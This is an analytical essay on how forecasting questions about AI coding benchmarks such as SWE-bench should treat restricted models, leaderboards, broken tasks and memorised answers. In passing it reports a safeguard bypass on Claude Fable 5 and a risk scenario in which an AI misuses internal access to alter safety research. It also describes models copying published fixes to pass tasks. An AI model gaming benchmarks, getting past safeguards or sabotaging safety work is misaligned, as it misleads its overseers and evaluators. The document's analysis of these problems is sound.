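A capability may be only a *rumour*, such as a leaked description with no score. A company may *publish a score for an unreleased model*, as OpenAI did for o3 in December 2024. A *restricted-access model* has published scores, but only users the company chooses may run it. A *generally available* model is open to anyone who signs up and pays.

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. On 26 March, a data leak revealed the model's existence, and Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model with early users, according to the background notes for *Claude Mythos released by…?*, a question on the prediction market Polymarket. On 7 April, Anthropic published the model's scores and gave a group of partners access.

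The leak couldn't have settled a question with a 90% threshold, because it gave no score to compare with it. The hard cases are models that the public can't use but that have a published score.

### What Anthropic disclosed about Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, gives the 93.9% as an average of five runs at the highest effort setting. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous leading model, had scored 80.8%. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, Mythos Preview scored 77.8% and Opus 4.6 scored 53.4%.

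Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without putting the model on general sale. Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to hold the model back, but it did so mainly because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers.

Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names 11 outside organisations as launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and mentions more than 40 others with access. They could use the model through Anthropic's API and three cloud services, at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. But the terms allowed only cybersecurity work, so rerunning SWE-bench Verified would apparently have broken them. Anthropic also gave outside testers access to the model to assess risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

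The coding score therefore depended on Anthropic's own checks. Anthropic had another Claude model compare each patch with the human fix and estimate the probability that the first model had memorised the fix. Anthropic then recalculated the scores without the suspicious tasks. At its standard cut-off, this removed 8–15% of the tasks in each of three versions of SWE-bench, and Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. On SWE-bench Verified, that leaves a lead of at least 9.6 points.

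This is stronger evidence for the lead than for the exact score. Anthropic found signs of memorisation. In one task, Mythos Preview worked out and tested its own solution, then submitted a patch with exactly the same helper functions as the human fix. Its results are also consistent with it having memorised some of the harder tasks. Vals AI's own results for a later model, Claude Opus 5, imply a score of about 97%, which makes a score in the mid-90s at least believable.

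### The first public model above 90%

On 28 May 2026, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a public model that it did not consider an advance on its most capable model. Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% on SWE-bench Verified, so for a time the best public Claude model was about five points behind a restricted one.

On 9 June, Anthropic then announced Claude Fable 5, which anyone could use, and Claude Mythos 5, which went only to vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair reports scores on SWE-bench Verified of 95% for Fable 5 and 95.5% for Mythos 5. Both are the same trained model with different safeguards, which are separate AI systems that detect risky requests, such as those about hacking or biology, and pass them to Opus 4.8.

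Fable 5 therefore seems to be the first generally available model above 90%. Anthropic's comparison table listed 80.6% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and no score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Vals AI had measured at 82.6%.

Fable 5's scores include the effect of its safeguards, which was only half a point on SWE-bench Verified but larger on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where some tasks look like hacking. The safeguards triggered on 20.9% of the Terminal-Bench runs, and Fable 5 scored 84.3% against 88.0% for Mythos 5. Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%, so Fable 5 lost most of its advantage over that older model. A question about public systems should use the score with safeguards, since the public gets the system with safeguards on. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which covers a later pair of models, also gives the Fable scores with safeguards on unless it notes otherwise.

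General availability can also end. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government imposed export controls on both models on 12 June, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

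The answer to "When did a public model first pass 90%?" is still 9 June. But on 30 June, the best Claude model the public could use was Opus 4.8, at 88.6%. A question about the best model available on 30 June would therefore have a different answer from one about the best model released by that date.

When Fable 5 came back, it also had a stricter safeguard, which flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The 95% score is from before this change. The new version may score slightly lower, though probably not below 90%, because flagged requests go to a model that scores 88.6% on its own.

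### How prediction markets treated Mythos and Fable

Kalshi, a US exchange where people trade contracts on future events, had a market on when Anthropic would release Mythos to the public. Solflare's *When will Anthropic release Mythos?* reproduces the market's rule, which required a release of "A model called Mythos" to the public, outside a closed beta. A release that required an expensive subscription would still count. The copy also names OpenAI as the source for verifying the outcome, presumably by mistake.

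Before the June announcement, traders gave Mythos a 90% chance of being released before 1 January 2027. Anthropic then released Fable 5 to the public, along with a Mythos model that the public could not use. According to the analytics site Octagon's *When will Anthropic release Mythos?* (2026), the price for a release before 1 August fell from 92% to 10% on 9 June. Some traders objected that Fable 5 was effectively Mythos under another name.

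Their argument has some force, because anyone who bet that the public would soon have a model as capable as Mythos Preview was wrong only about the name. But the rule was clear, and the name had always been a risk. In April, traders on Manifold's *Will "Mythos-class" model be called Mythos?* gave only a 59% chance that a public model would carry the name by the start of 2028.

Kalshi added another market on Anthropic's next "Mythos-class" model. Hari (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mythos Release Date Odds* that on 1 September, when Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, the newer market closed early and paid YES because of Fable 5.1, while the original market did not pay. Hari attributes the difference entirely to the clause about who may use the model. But the name mattered just as much, because Fable 5.1 met the original market's access condition and was ruled out only by its name.

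Polymarket's rule was less strict. It counted any public model called Claude Mythos, as well as any that Anthropic or "a consensus of credible reporting" confirmed to be the one in the March leak. Public access included an open waiting list but not a closed beta.

Whether Fable 5 met this rule is debatable. Anthropic described it as a configuration of a new model, which suggests that it was not the one in the leak. Nolan (2026), writing in Fortune, called it the first Mythos-tier model for the public, which puts it in the same class but does not necessarily make it the same model. But Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic was releasing a public version of the model it had once considered too disruptive. News reports are weak evidence of whether two models are identical, because reporters rarely need to make that distinction.

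Polymarket later blurred the distinction between Fable 5 and Claude Mythos further. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5, Polymarket opened a question about its return that described it as "also known as" Claude Mythos. A subsequent question avoided the problem by counting any model that Anthropic officially calls "Mythos-class" or something similar.

### A question about ability instead of a name

Manifold's question *When will a Claude Mythos Preview-level coding model be available* was closer to what most forecasters presumably wanted to know. A model from any company could qualify if people in the US could use it without a waiting list and it matched Mythos Preview on at least three of five coding benchmarks. The required scores included 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro.

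Only scores from each benchmark's official leaderboard counted, but the scores a rival had to match were ones Anthropic had reported from its own tests. The rival therefore had to match them under another organisation's testing conditions, possibly with a weaker scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had scored about four points lower with the SWE-bench team's minimal scaffold than in Anthropic's own test.

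Developer-reported scores would not have been enough to qualify Fable 5 on launch day anyway. Anthropic reported scores above the required level for it on two of the five benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. For the multilingual and multimodal versions of SWE-bench, Anthropic gave scores only for Mythos 5, which reached the required level on the multilingual version but not the multimodal one. Anthropic had also moved from Terminal-Bench 2.0, the version named in the question, to version 2.1.

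The question had an exception under which it would resolve at once if Anthropic released Mythos Preview, or a model that it explicitly presented as the same model or an equally capable successor. On 9 June, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 was an upgrade to Mythos Preview and that Fable 5 was the same underlying model as Mythos 5. This is a strong argument for resolving the question to June. Fable 5 passes hacking requests to a weaker model, so it is arguably not equally capable, but that matters little in a question about coding.

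Traders had considered June the most likely month, giving it a 32% chance in one copy of the question on Manifold and 20% in another. The rule also used the model's release date, not the date its scores appeared on the leaderboards. Unless the exception applied, a model released in June could therefore have settled the question for June even if its scores came out months later.

A question can also define "released" too loosely. Manifold's *Claude Fable released by June 17?* resolved YES on 9 June, which was clearly correct. But its definition also accepted access through an API or a listing in a major cloud service's catalogue. Mythos Preview's partners had that kind of access in April, so a literal reading of the same definition might have counted that model as released, even though almost nobody could use it.

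### o3 and the programming contests

Requiring public access can change the answer as well as delay it, because the model that achieved a score may never be released. The o3 that OpenAI announced in December 2024 scored 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, but the slightly different version released in April 2025 scored just under 70%. If both are single-attempt scores, a question with a 70% threshold would have resolved YES on the announced model but not on the released one. Mythos Preview did not become a public product either, because Anthropic replaced it with Mythos 5.

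In September 2025, OpenAI reported results from the World Finals of the ICPC, a programming contest for university teams. Its entry combined GPT-5, which was already public, with an unreleased experimental reasoning model. Together they solved all 12 problems, one more than the best human team. GPT-5 found correct solutions to 11. The experimental model solved the hardest one and also chose which solutions to submit.

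A question about whether any AI system could solve every problem would resolve YES if unreleased models counted. If only public models counted, even GPT-5's 11 solutions might not count, because GPT-5 did not choose which programs to submit. But outsiders had more reason to trust this result than a score a company measured itself, because the contest's judges marked the programs.

### Should unreleased models count?

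Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview supports counting unreleased models. In a risk report, Anthropic wrote that its staff used the model heavily for coding, generating data and other work. The report also considers whether an AI system could misuse its access inside a company, for instance by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic did not believe that Mythos Preview had dangerous goals of its own, but a model can pose this kind of risk even if no customer ever uses it. A forecaster who wants early warning of such risks therefore needs a question that includes internal models.

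If a question counts only public models, forecasters also have to predict events that have little to do with how well a model can repair software. Fable 5's release date depended on how soon Anthropic considered its safeguards strong enough, and its return depended on the US government.

Outsiders can't run an unreleased model to check its score. The developer picks the scaffold, the budget and the benchmarks, and it can withhold a disappointing result and choose when to publish a good one. Anthropic published Mythos Preview's scores six weeks after the model was first widely used inside the company. Even if the early version could have reached 90% in February, no forecasting question could have counted it then, because its scores were unpublished. In practice, forecasters answering a question that includes unreleased models are predicting when a company will first announce a score, which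 is as much a business decision as a release date.

An independent tester can check a model's score even if the public cannot use the model. For example, Artificial Analysis graded the answers of the restricted Mythos 5 on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, and reported a score of 28.6%. A question could accept a restricted model if an independent tester had confirmed its score. This seems a better rule than requiring public access for questions about what AI can do, because it gives readers a reason to trust the score before the model is released. Questions about how AI will affect ordinary programmers should require public access, because those programmers can't use a model that only vetted partners may run.

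Whether to count systems the public cannot use may matter more in future. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it still limited access to a small set of vetted organisations, as Hari notes. A company could also keep a stronger model entirely for internal use. Public models already score so high on SWE-bench Verified that such a model could add only a few points, but on a harder benchmark it could pass the question's threshold years before any public model.

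## Whose number settles the question, and on which version of the test?

In the summer of 2026, a forecaster looking for the best score on SWE-bench Verified could find 79.2% on the benchmark's own leaderboard, 95.5% in an Anthropic system card and 97.0% in Vals AI's tests. Unless a question specifies a resolution source, people can dispute which of these scores counts, and they span almost 18 points. The benchmark's name also doesn't specify which set of tasks was used, because testers leave out different tasks and maintainers repair faulty ones. Repairs to SWE-bench Pro changed or removed two thirds of its tasks.

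### What the SWE-bench leaderboard accepts

SWE-bench keeps all official submissions and the submission instructions in a public repository. A team submits its results as a pull request with the grading output and logs. Martinez and Franch (2025) point out in *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* that teams don't have to explain how their systems work, and many companies don't. A mark on SWE-bench's front page shows which runs the maintainers performed or checked themselves.

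SWE-bench Verified scores are single-attempt by convention, according to the website CodeSOTA, but this convention limits only how many patches are graded. The maintainers say the leaderboard includes systems that make several attempts and review them. Best-of-n with selection therefore counts on this leaderboard, while pass@k doesn't.

The early leaderboard separated assisted entries from unassisted ones, but that split had disappeared by May 2026. The Verified table dates from August 2024, yet some of its entries have earlier dates. According to Martinez and Franch (2026), in *What’s in a Benchmark?*, these are older systems, such as Agentless, that OpenAI had tested on the new task set. The maintainers kept the dates these systems already had on another SWE-bench table. Someone asking when a system first reached 30% on Verified could therefore get a date from before Verified existed.

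The largest change came with the minimal scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, which the maintainers announced in July 2025. They had originally wanted to compare models, but the leaderboard had filled up with elaborate systems, so they created a separate table, SWE-bench Bash Only. That table is now the default view of Verified, and visitors have to use a menu to see the full table. A question written in early 2025 about "the top score on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard" meant the full table, but a resolver who opens the site today sees Bash Only first.

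Even the minimal table mixes results from two versions of the scaffold. Version 1 extracted commands from the model's text and, where possible, ran models at the least random setting. Version 2 uses the models' built-in tool calling and does not change the randomness setting. SWE-bench warns that results from the two versions may not be comparable.

### How the leaderboard missed the record

On 18 September 2025, Martinez and Franch counted 133 entries in the Verified table, with a best score of 76.8%. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, retrieved the table again on 30 July 2026 and found 134 entries, none of them from 2026, and a best score of 79.2%. A question about whether the table's top entry would reach 80% by the end of July 2026 would have resolved NO, although Anthropic had by then publicly reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, 93.9% for Claude Mythos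 Preview and 95% for Claude Fable 5.

A score gets into the full table only if someone submits it. Almost two thirds of the organisations in the Verified table were companies, and half of those companies had fewer than 50 employees. A small company gains attention from a high place on a public leaderboard, while a large developer can announce its score itself. The table and the announcement can disagree even when one company supplies both figures. Anthropic submitted results in 2025, and its entry for Claude Opus 4 was 73.2%, but its launch announcement gave 72.5% without parallel attempts.

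The minimal-scaffold table has a shorter but irregular lag. The maintainers ran the benchmark on current models for it in February 2026. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed the results because the developers had not reported them themselves, and noted that the official leaderboard is "infrequently updated". The run included MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese model released only a week earlier, but left out GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's best coding model at the time, perhaps because it was not yet available through OpenAI's API. A forecaster therefore can't predict when a model's score will appear by adding a fixed delay to its expected release date.

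Luck, or the way the site orders ties, could well decide a market on which system is in first place. The two leading systems in the full table each solved 396 tasks, 378 of them the same. Liu and colleagues tested every pair of neighbours in the top 30 and found no statistically significant differences. The resolver might not even know which model won, because only 61 of the 134 entries name a single model in a usable form.

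### Developers' announcements and independent runs

Developers usually publish a model's score when they release the model, so a question that relies on their scores can be resolved with little or no delay. But a developer can also stop publishing scores. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended that other developers stop too. Anthropic continued to report them. Any later question about which company reports the highest score would have been missing one of the main competitors.

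Independent testers apply one method to every model, but their scores aren't always lower than the developers'. CAIS measured 56.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro, while Anthropic had reported 53.4%. For GPT-5.4, CAIS measured 54.7% even in OpenAI's own scaffold, while OpenAI had reported 57.7%. If the threshold were 55%, GPT-5.4 would have passed only on OpenAI's figure, and Opus 4.6 only on CAIS's.

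Testers also lose interest in a benchmark once the best models solve nearly all of it. Vals AI has archived its SWE-bench Verified page, last updated on 1 September 2026, and doesn't run new models on the benchmark. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed", and its default graph leaves out every result from before the February 2026 upgrade. In mid-September, Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro leaderboard still had no entries for Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 or OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra, according to Morph. Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied published solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

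| Source | What counts | Tasks | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, full table | Results that teams submit, from any kind of system | 500 | No entries from 2026 by 30 July |
| SWE-bench, minimal scaffold | The maintainers' runs in mini-SWE-agent | 500 | Large update in February |
| Developers | Whatever the company chooses to publish | 477, 489 or 500 | OpenAI stopped in February |
| Epoch AI | Its own runs, in a simple loop or a developer's product | 484 | New scaffold and limits from February |
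| Vals AI | Its own runs, mostly in mini-SWE-agent | 500 | No new models |
| Scale AI | Its own runs on SWE-bench Pro | 731 | Three leading models missing in mid-September |
| CAIS | Its own runs on SWE-bench Pro, in Terminus-2 | 731 | Scores on its public dashboard |

A leaderboard that stays online but stops updating can mislead a resolver more easily than one that goes offline. The resolver may compare the top score with the threshold and resolve NO without noticing that nobody has tested the newest models. When a leaderboard goes offline, the resolver knows to look for a substitute, as Metaculus's administrators do.

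### How much can missing tasks change a score?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported scores on fewer than the full 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, although Anthropic got all 500 to run for later models. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks, which have faults such as tests that need a network connection or conflicting software versions. Epoch AI also changed the list of tests for one of the tasks it kept.

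Those 16 tasks could change a score by at most 3.2 points (16/500), if a system failed all of them and solved the rest. By the same calculation, the maximum is 2.2 points for the 11 tasks missing from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score and 4.6 points for the 23 missing from GPT-5's.

Near a threshold, the possible error is smaller, and it is larger in one direction than the other. Suppose a system solves S of the 500 tasks and a tester leaves out m of them. If the system would have failed every missing task, its score becomes S/(500 − m). If it would have solved them all, its score becomes (S − m)/(500 − m). The table shows both cases for a system that solves 450 tasks, or 90% of the full set.

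| Tasks run | Left out | Score if it solves all the missing tasks | Score if it fails them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 489 | 11 | 89.8% | 92.0% |
| 484 | 16 | 89.7% | 93.0% |
| 477 | 23 | 89.5% | 94.3% |

Leaving out tasks can therefore raise this system's score by several points but lower it by at most half a point. The real effect is probably well below the maximum, because 11 of Epoch AI's 16 missing tasks were each solved in at least one of the maintainers' minimal-scaffold runs. If the system in the example solved those 11, it would score 90.7% on the remaining 484. A difference that small matters only if the score is within a point of the threshold.

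Official task sets can also shrink without a change of name. An older SWE-bench page lists 517 tasks for SWE-bench Multimodal, whose issues include images, while the current front page lists 480.

### What happened when people checked the tests

OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified after an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. OpenAI reported that 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults in the tests or the description. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one task's tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the description, so a working fix fails if it names the function something else. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description didn't mention.

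The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI had picked because o3 struggled with them. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. Claude Opus 5 later scored 97.0% in Vals AI's tests, above the 83.6% that would have been the maximum if all 82 were impossible. It failed only 15 tasks, so it passed at least 67 of the 82.

Memory of the fixes may explain some of those passes. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of Django had introduced the parameter the tests required. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce parts of some tasks or their fixes from memory. But a strong model might also guess what the tests require from the style of the surrounding code, and OpenAI's audit doesn't show how many points came from memory.

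OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents under human supervision marked 200 tasks as broken, and a review by software engineers, with five assigned to each task, marked 249. A separate full audit, described on the forum LessWrong in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

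The "broken" tasks include some that are too easy to pass as well as some that are too hard. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and it could not have exceeded 70% if 30% of them were unsolvable. In 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers chose as the main fault tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. Correcting the tests could therefore lower some scores and raise others.

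The most thorough repair is SWE-Bench Pro V2, for which 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing tasks. Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89, leaving 642. Counting all 480 of the repaired and removed tasks as faulty would overstate the old version's problems, because for 223 of the repaired tasks only the marking files changed. When engineers corrected an instruction after a confirmed complaint, a colleague who had seen neither the original task nor the human fix wrote a solution from the new text. The team kept the correction only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

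Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the repaired set, failing four tasks. The repairs can't be credited with the whole rise from 80.3%, because Opus 5 is also a newer model. Removing the 89 tasks could account for a good part of it, since a system that solved all 642 remaining tasks and none of the 89 would have scored 87.8% on the old set. Some of the repairs clearly helped too. The old marking software had wrongly failed 44 runs by Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 because the model's changes clashed with the hidden tests, and the new software failed none for that reason. Of 27 tasks with corrected instructions, 18 had not been solved by any system before the correction.

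Blocking shortcuts, by contrast, lowered scores. One leading model had copied published fixes in 351 of the tasks it solved. When the testers cut off its access to those fixes, it failed 114 of the 351, a loss of 15.6 percentage points on the full set of 731 tasks. Dan and colleagues also describe a rival repair of the benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, in which blocking such access turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes.

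At least three public versions of SWE-bench Pro therefore exist, and a question that gives only the name could refer to any of them. The Manifold market on the top SWE-bench Pro score at the start of 2027 relies on Scale AI's public leaderboard. If Scale AI replaced the old results with V2's before the deadline, the answer would jump to about 99% without any new model. If it kept the old table, the market could resolve far lower, even though most of the team that published the higher score works at Scale AI.

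### What should a resolver do when a score is later discredited?

The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1, an open-source coding model, first reported 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. AiCybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1* explains that the developers' outdated test environment had let the model see later versions of the code, which contained the fixes. They reran the test in the official environment and published 76.2%. A question about whether an open-source model would reach 80% would have resolved YES based on the first score and NO based on the corrected one.

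If the question is still open, the resolver should use the corrected figure. The original run broke the benchmark's rules because the model had access to answers it was not supposed to see, so the 81.4% was not a valid score.

A fault in the benchmark itself, by contrast, should not reopen a question. When OpenAI declared SWE-bench Verified unsuitable for the best models, the scores that companies had already achieved on it remained true. Forecasters had been predicting performance on that set of tasks, including its bad tests. If every newly found fault could reopen a question, few questions on either benchmark would stay resolved. For the same reason, a question with an 80% threshold should still resolve NO if a system scored 78% on the old version of the test but would have scored 85% after repairs.

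Memorisation is harder to deal with. AI Digest's rule allows the resolver to adjust or disqualify scores affected by it, but OpenAI found signs of contamination in every model it probed, so disqualifying every affected model could leave no valid scores. To adjust a score, the resolver needs an estimate of how many points memorisation added, like the one from Anthropic's check on Mythos Preview. Without such an estimate, a general suspicion that a model was trained on the answers seems too weak a reason to disqualify its score.

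Deducting every suspicious task can also lower a score too much. In the case of the 351 copied fixes, cancelling all of those passes would have lowered the score by 48 points, three times as much as the new run did, because the model could solve most of those tasks without copying. Only a new run could show this, and even then some of the 114 failures may have been due to ordinary variation between runs.

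The hardest cases arise when a score is corrected after the question has resolved. Traders need payouts to be final, or the losing side would have a reason to keep searching for faults in the winning score. But researchers also use resolved questions to measure how well people forecast, and a false answer distorts those results. A reasonable compromise is to leave real-money payouts alone and correct the public record, including forecasters' accuracy scores where the platform can recalculate them.

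A resolver who hears of a problem before the payout should wait for a new run if one is likely soon. Resolving OB-1 to NO immediately, for example, would have been wrong, because the system regained first place on Terminal-Bench after a rerun with the correct time limits.

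## By how many months do these definitions move a resolution date?

On SWE-bench Verified, the date on which AI first reached 80% varies by up to 11 months depending on which systems count. For 90%, the difference is about two months, because scores were rising much faster by then. As of the end of July 2026, no system on the benchmark's own full leaderboard had reached either score.

### The dates for four thresholds

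The table gives the earliest date found for each kind of score. The developers' single-attempt scores are for models that anyone could use. The last column is based on all published scores, including pass@k scores and those of unreleased models.

| Threshold | Minimal scaffold (earliest possible date) | Entry on the full leaderboard | Developer's single attempt | Best-of-n with selection | Any published score |
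|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | September 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, 70.0% | 15 May 2025: Refact.ai, 70.4% | 16 May 2025: codex-1, 72.1% | February 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 70.3% | 20 December 2024: o3, 71.7% |
| 75% | November 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, 76.4% | By July 2025: Trae, 75.2% | September 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, 77.2% | 22 May 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, 80.2% | 16 May 2025: codex-1, 83.9% (pass@8) |
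| 80% | 16 April 2026: Claude Opus 4.7, 82.0% | Not reached by 30 July 2026 | 24 November 2025: Claude Opus 4.5, 80.9% | 22 May 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, 80.2% | 16 May 2025: codex-1, 83.9% (pass@8) |
| 90% | 9 June 2026: Claude Fable 5, 95.0% | Not reached by 30 July 2026 | 9 June 2026: Claude Fable 5, 95.0% | No score found | 7 April 2026: Claude Mythos Preview, 93.9% |

Among the cells that have a date, the earliest and latest dates are about nine months apart at 70%, six at 75%, 11 at 80% and two at 90%.

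Some of these dates are uncertain. The minimal-scaffold scores come from Vals AI, which doesn't publish the dates of its runs, so the table uses the models' release dates. The 70% entry meets the threshold exactly, with 350 of the 500 tasks solved. Verdent's *Claude Sonnet 5* lists an older Vals AI figure of 69.8% for the same model, which is one task fewer. A resolver with only that figure would have waited about two more months, for Gemini 3 Pro.

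The leaderboard dates come from the companies that submitted the entries. Vakhreev (2025), in *Refact.ai is now the #1 open-source AI Agent on SWE-bench*, announced on 15 May that the system had solved 352 tasks, but placed it only "among the top ranks", so another entry may have passed 70% slightly earlier. *Trae Agent* (2025) reports first place with 75.2% and dates from July, though one forum commenter put that result in June.

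The top score on the leaderboard then stayed just below 80%. Sonar (2026) announced on 19 February that its agent had taken first place with 79.2%, four tasks below the threshold. Verdent lists the same score for another system, Live-SWE-agent, on 24 November 2025. Liu and colleagues found no higher score in the table on 30 July 2026.

Two of the 70% dates depend on incomplete task sets. Codex-1's 72.1% covers 477 tasks, and would be 68.8% of the full 500 if the model had failed all the others. The first developer-reported single attempt above 70% would then be Claude 4's on 22 May, six days later. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's selected score would also fall to 68.8%. The next selected score above 70% in the sources is Trae's 70.6% on 19 May, almost three months later.

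Codex-1's pass@8 score still meets the threshold after the same correction, but only just. Forum commenters quoted the exact score as 83.86%, which corresponds to 400 of 477 tasks. Those 400 tasks are exactly 80.0% of 500.

The missing selected score at 90% makes little practical difference, because a question that allows selection normally allows single attempts too. Fable 5 would have settled such a question on 9 June 2026, when AWS (2026) announced that the model was generally available.

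### The 80% threshold in detail

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic published a score of 80.2% for Claude Sonnet 4, obtained by selecting among several attempts. The first single-attempt score above 80% came 186 days (about six months) later, with Claude Opus 4.5. Between those dates, the answer to a question with an 80% threshold depended on whether scores selected from several attempts counted.

Outlook Business' *Anthropic Unveils Claude Opus 4.5, to Challenge ChatGPT & Gemini* called Opus 4.5 the first model to cross 80%, which is correct for single attempts. But with selection among several attempts, Sonnet 4 had crossed 80% in May and Sonnet 4.5 had reached 82.0% in September. A resolver who relied on press reports could easily have missed both earlier results.

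Opus 4.5's exact score is slightly unclear, but it passes 80% on either available figure. *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Opus 4.5* (Kanchwala, 2025) gives 80.9% for Opus 4.5 and 77.2% for Sonnet 4.5, a difference of 3.7 points. The text of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* puts the difference at 4.3 points at the highest effort setting, which would give Opus 4.5 a score of 81.5% when added to Sonnet 4.5's published score.

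The date for selection is more fragile, because Sonnet 4's score of 80.2% is 401 tasks, only one more than the threshold. If it had solved two fewer, the first selected score to reach 80% would have been Sonnet 4.5's in September, and the gap between the two definitions would have been two months instead of six.

Requiring a minimal scaffold delays resolution by almost five more months. Vals AI measured 76.4% for Opus 4.5 and 78.2% for its successor, Opus 4.6. The first model it found above 80% seems to be Opus 4.7. There's An AI For That dates the developer-reported score for Opus 4.7, 87.6%, to 16 April 2026, nearly 11 months after Sonnet 4's selected score. All of these figures are for the same 500 tasks.

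### Converting points into months

A simple rule explains most of these delays. Suppose one definition gives scores that are always g points higher than another's, and both rise by r points a month. When the higher score reaches the threshold, the lower one still has g points to go, which takes g/r months:

shift in months = gap in points ÷ points gained per month

The best single-attempt score for a public model rose from 72.7% on 22 May 2025 to 80.9% on 24 November, or about 1.3 points a month. Anthropic's best score rose from 80.8% for Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 to 93.9% for Mythos Preview on 7 April, or about 6.5 points a month.

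The next table applies both rates to four gaps from earlier sections. The 11-point gap is the largest that Epoch AI reported between scaffolds for GPT-5.

| Source of the gap | Gap in points | Shift at the mid-2025 rate | Shift at the early-2026 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal scaffold against developer's score, Opus 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.4 months | 0.7 months |
| Selection against single attempt, Sonnet 4 | 7.5 | 5.6 months | 1.1 months |
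| Change of scaffold, GPT-5 (maximum) | 11.0 | 8.2 months | 1.7 months |
| Pass@8 against single attempt, codex-1 | 11.7 | 8.7 months | 1.8 months |

Vague wording moves a resolution date most when progress is slow. The same disagreement about scaffolds could therefore have moved a date by eight months in 2025 but by less than two in early 2026.

For Sonnet 4, the rule gives 5.6 months, close to the actual six. But this is a weak test, because the rate and the delay come from the same two models. A fairer test is to apply the mid-2025 rate to a later model. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 4.5 points lower in the minimal scaffold, so the rule would have predicted that a minimal-scaffold score would reach 80% about 3.4 months later, in early March 2026. No minimal-scaffold score reached 80% before 16 April, so the prediction was at least five weeks too early.

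A forecaster in May 2025 would have done much worse, because only the past rate was available. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* (2026) lists Anthropic's single-attempt scores in order. In the three months before Claude 4 came out, they rose from 63.7% to 72.7%, or about 3.1 points a month. At that rate, a 7.5-point gap would have closed by early August 2025. It took until late November, because progress slowed to less than half that rate. Keenable also warns that Anthropic changed its scaffold, prompts and number of trials between releases, so part of any measured rate reflects changes in method.

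The rule is therefore more useful for explaining a delay afterwards than for predicting one. A forecaster can often work out the gap from published scores, but the future rate is nearly as hard to predict as the resolution date.

### Where the rule fails

Scores jump when companies release models, whereas the rule assumes that they rise smoothly. If one release raises every kind of score past the threshold, the delay can be far shorter than the rule suggests. Gao and Tian (2025), in *Trae Achieves #1 on SWE-bench Verified*, reported on 19 May that Trae had reached 70.6% with selection. The best of its three models solved at most 62.6% of the tasks in a single attempt, so selection had added at least eight points. At 1.3 points a month, that gain would take about six months. But codex-1 had passed 70% in a single attempt three days before the report, and Claude 4 did so three days after it.

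The result was similar at 90%. The best public Claude model scored 88.6% at the start of June 2026, and its successor, Fable 5, scored 95.0% both in Anthropic's tests and in Vals AI's minimal scaffold, so the choice of source didn't change the date.

The delay can also be far longer. Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5 and scored 0.1 points lower, and at that rate the gap would never close. Keenable instead lists 81.42% for Opus 4.6, from runs in which Anthropic had modified the prompt. That score gives a rise of about 0.2 points a month. A forecaster who applied this rate to an 11-point gap would have predicted a delay of more than four years, but Mythos Preview raised the record by 13 points two months after Opus 4.6 came out.

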